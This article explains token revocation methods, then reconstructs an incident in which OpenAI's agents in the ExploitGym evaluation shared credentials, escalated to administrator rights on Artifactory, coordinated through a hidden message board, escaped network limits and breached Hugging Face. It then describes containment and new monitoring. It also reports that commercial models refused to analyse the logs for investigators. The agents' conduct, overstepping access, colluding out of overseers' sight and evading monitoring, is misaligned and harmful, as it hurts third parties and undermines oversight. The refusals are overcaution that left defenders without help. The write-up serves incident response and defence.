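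Other APIs check the token with the authorization server at each use, which is called introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next request. But every API call requires a second call to the authorization server, and if that server goes down, the API has to reject every request or accept tokens unchecked. Many APIs save time by caching each answer for a minute or so, which can delay revocation by up to that long.

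In continuous access evaluation, the identity service sends the API a message when something important changes, such as when an administrator disables an account or resets its password. The API then refuses that account's tokens even if they haven't expired, and the caller has to return to the authorization server. Microsoft uses this method in its own cloud services, where a message can take up to 15 minutes to have an effect.

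Suppose the shop revokes a token 55 minutes before it expires, while a thief is using it to read ten customers' orders a minute.

| How the order system checks the token | Longest delay | Orders the thief can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 55 minutes | 550 |
| Introspection, with answers remembered for a minute | 1 minute | 10 |
| Continuous access evaluation | 15 minutes | 150 |

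Because Microsoft can revoke these tokens early, it lets them last up to 28 hours for programs that support the method. A thief could therefore use a stolen token for more than a day if the message revoking it never arrived.

Revoking one token does almost nothing to stop the shop's agent under any of these methods, because the harness fetches another unless the shop has disabled the agent's identity.

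An attacker who steals the authorization server's signing key can make tokens that the server never issued. An API that checks only signatures will accept them, and the server can't list them for revocation because it has no record of them. The server's owner has to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old one.

### A shared credential at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in using other people's exposed credentials. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI ran on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of them shared one Artifactory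 credential.

That credential also let agents leave files for one another, and in May they began using Artifactory as a message board without needing to exploit any flaw. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights, then created their own administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

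The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. Late on 4 July, their heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a break-in. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the revocation under 4 July, but OpenAI's later report dates it to 5 July.

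OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used and restricted the requests they could make to Artifactory. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

These repairs would have been a suitable response to a thief who had found a password and a flaw. But the new runs still gave agents the same kind of task and a reason to look for another way around it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

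By early on 8 July, agents had got past the environment's network limits and reached the public internet.

Keeping the evaluation off would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since Wijk and colleagues trace it to ExploitGym runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance in early July, although the responders to the June alert had described the board.

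### Fourteen exposed keys

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. It confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the users' accounts, then posted them on a new message board, where agents in other runs could retrieve them.

The owners of these 14 credentials had not authorized OpenAI's agents to use them, and no person had told the agents to do so. The breach was therefore a case of found keys, much larger than the café's. It was also partly a case of steering, because agents acted on messages from other agents that had no right to direct them. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack.

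If Hugging Face had revoked the 14 credentials on 10 July, it would have closed one way in, but by the next day that would no longer have been enough. Early on 11 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain credentials for its production systems, and posted them on the board 26 minutes later. By 13 July they had also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They gained administrator access to several of its server clusters less than 13 hours after first running their own code on one of its machines.

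The agents downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain the benchmark's challenges and solutions. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked.

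According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the flaws, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also reported the attack to the police and other law enforcement agencies.

It is hard to tell how much this shortened the attack. The last action Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July, but many of the agents' runs had already ended on the 12th, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. The intruder had moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the response could have started sooner.

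### The alert of 19 July

Replacing credentials at Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems but couldn't stop them from running at OpenAI. On 13 July, agents had also stolen the key Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate OpenAI test, running on a different internal model, found a copy that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read. They used it to make themselves a new administrator token.

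Stopping the runs that stole the key would not have prevented this, because the key was still where other agents could find it. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have helped either, since anyone with the key could create more.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related API calls by accounts connected with Artifactory. At 14:43, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

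That was much faster than in June, when the run continued after the alert. Even so, most of the harm on 19 July came between the alert and the halt. By the time OpenAI stopped the runs, it had to deal with hundreds of exposed secrets as well as a misbehaving agent.

### What each company could see alone

To Hugging Face, the attack looked like an outsider abusing stolen credentials. Many of the requests carried valid tokens for its users and services but came from machines it didn't recognise. Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of actions that an automated agent was responsible, but it couldn't tell which model the agent used or who was running it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as the victim's view, which lacked a fact only OpenAI could supply.

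OpenAI had records of its agents' calls and reasoning, so in principle it could have found the attack without help. Unlike Hugging Face, it could also halt the agents. But nobody at OpenAI had connected those records with a breach at another company. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
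|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | Agents were scanning its network and using Artifactory as a message board |
| 5 July | Nothing | Someone or something had broken into Artifactory as an administrator |
| 16–17 July | An unknown agent had used stolen credentials | Hugging Face had reported a breach |
| 19 July | No new evidence about the attacker's identity | Its agents were probably behind unusual identity-related calls |
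| 20 July | OpenAI held credentials that the intruder had taken | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

As with the café's key, one company had the log and another had the trace. Hugging Face had requests with no matching trace, which normally suggests a thief. OpenAI had traces of calls to a service whose logs it couldn't read.

The credentials connected the two investigations. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. A matching credential alone could have been a coincidence, because two unrelated intruders can find the same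 leaked key, but the server name and storage account made that much less likely.

While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, which gave it more evidence than most victims can recover. It matched these logs to its own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Schneier's extract. It needed a language model to do this quickly, but the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs within the company. It recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need one.

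The two views also lead to different conclusions about blame. Hugging Face reported a crime by an unknown attacker, while OpenAI described an accident during a test. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet.

### Containing the agents

OpenAI's response after 19 July covered the four steps for stopping an agent, though not in a neat order.

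| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt the runs | Stopped ExploitGym, blocked new runs of it, and later shut down the models involved |
| Withdraw access | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, cut off outbound network access and removed Artifactory from the agents' environment |
| Undo the effects | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed files they had published and rebuilt the affected systems |
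| Restart | Allowed work to resume case by case, with restrictions on networks and more monitoring |

Halting the models took longer than switching off one test. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped, and the company had locked away the models' weights, the files a model needs to run. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version still in light use and shut it down. A company that runs many versions of an agent needs to know where they all are before it can be sure it has halted them.

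Some of the effects were in the models. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using tools they weren't supposed to use, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Some agents had also learned to work with others through improvised channels. Rebuilding a server doesn't remove behaviour a model has learned, so OpenAI had reason to stop using the model as well as to stop the test.

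Neither company could undo the copying. Rebuilding Hugging Face's machines didn't erase the downloaded source code, and any password in that code needed replacing even if nobody had used it yet. OpenAI removed the files it knew about from the outside storage account, but agents had published results on several other public services.

### Changes to access and monitoring

OpenAI has since narrowed its research systems' network access and now requires risky code from models to run inside virtual machines, which are isolated simulated computers. It is adding a second, independent layer of network restrictions around those machines and alerts for attempts to bypass those restrictions. It has also expanded its monitoring of changes to accounts and permissions, and is adding decoys.

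Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also paused some of its work with advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI is also expanding its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to cover training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is building tools to end tests automatically when nobody answers and to halt every run of a particular agent or test across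 the company.

On 27 June, responders had understood much of what the agents were doing, but they didn't stop the run. Under the new rule, when responders are unsure about a serious case, they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and it depends on the monitor rating the behaviour as serious.

If both half-hour targets hold, OpenAI should be able to pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor finding it. That is much less than the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. It would still have been too slow to keep the first production credentials off the message board, where an agent posted them within 26 minutes.

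In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". Fortune wrote that OpenAI didn't seem to have known about the message board. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, shows that some staff had seen it, but that its existence and importance weren't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

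OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on the board and in their reasoning. But OpenAI tested this monitoring on an attack it already understood, and an alert only helps if the people who receive it stop the run.

### The test of auto-review

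The agents in the July attack ran without auto-review, Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from some of those runs. It found, preliminarily, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

OpenAI doesn't report the miss rate, the number of runs or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the result, because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside the scope of their investigation. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They had kept looking for other routes when the network blocked them, and because hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned, one missed action could have been enough for the breach to continue.

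In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that Codex customers use. Agents then attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as they did with the simpler instructions OpenAI normally gives research models. For companies that use agents, this suggests that the July tests exaggerate how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way. The result is less reassuring for companies that test models without the safeguards in the Codex setup, as OpenAI has to do to learn what its models can do.
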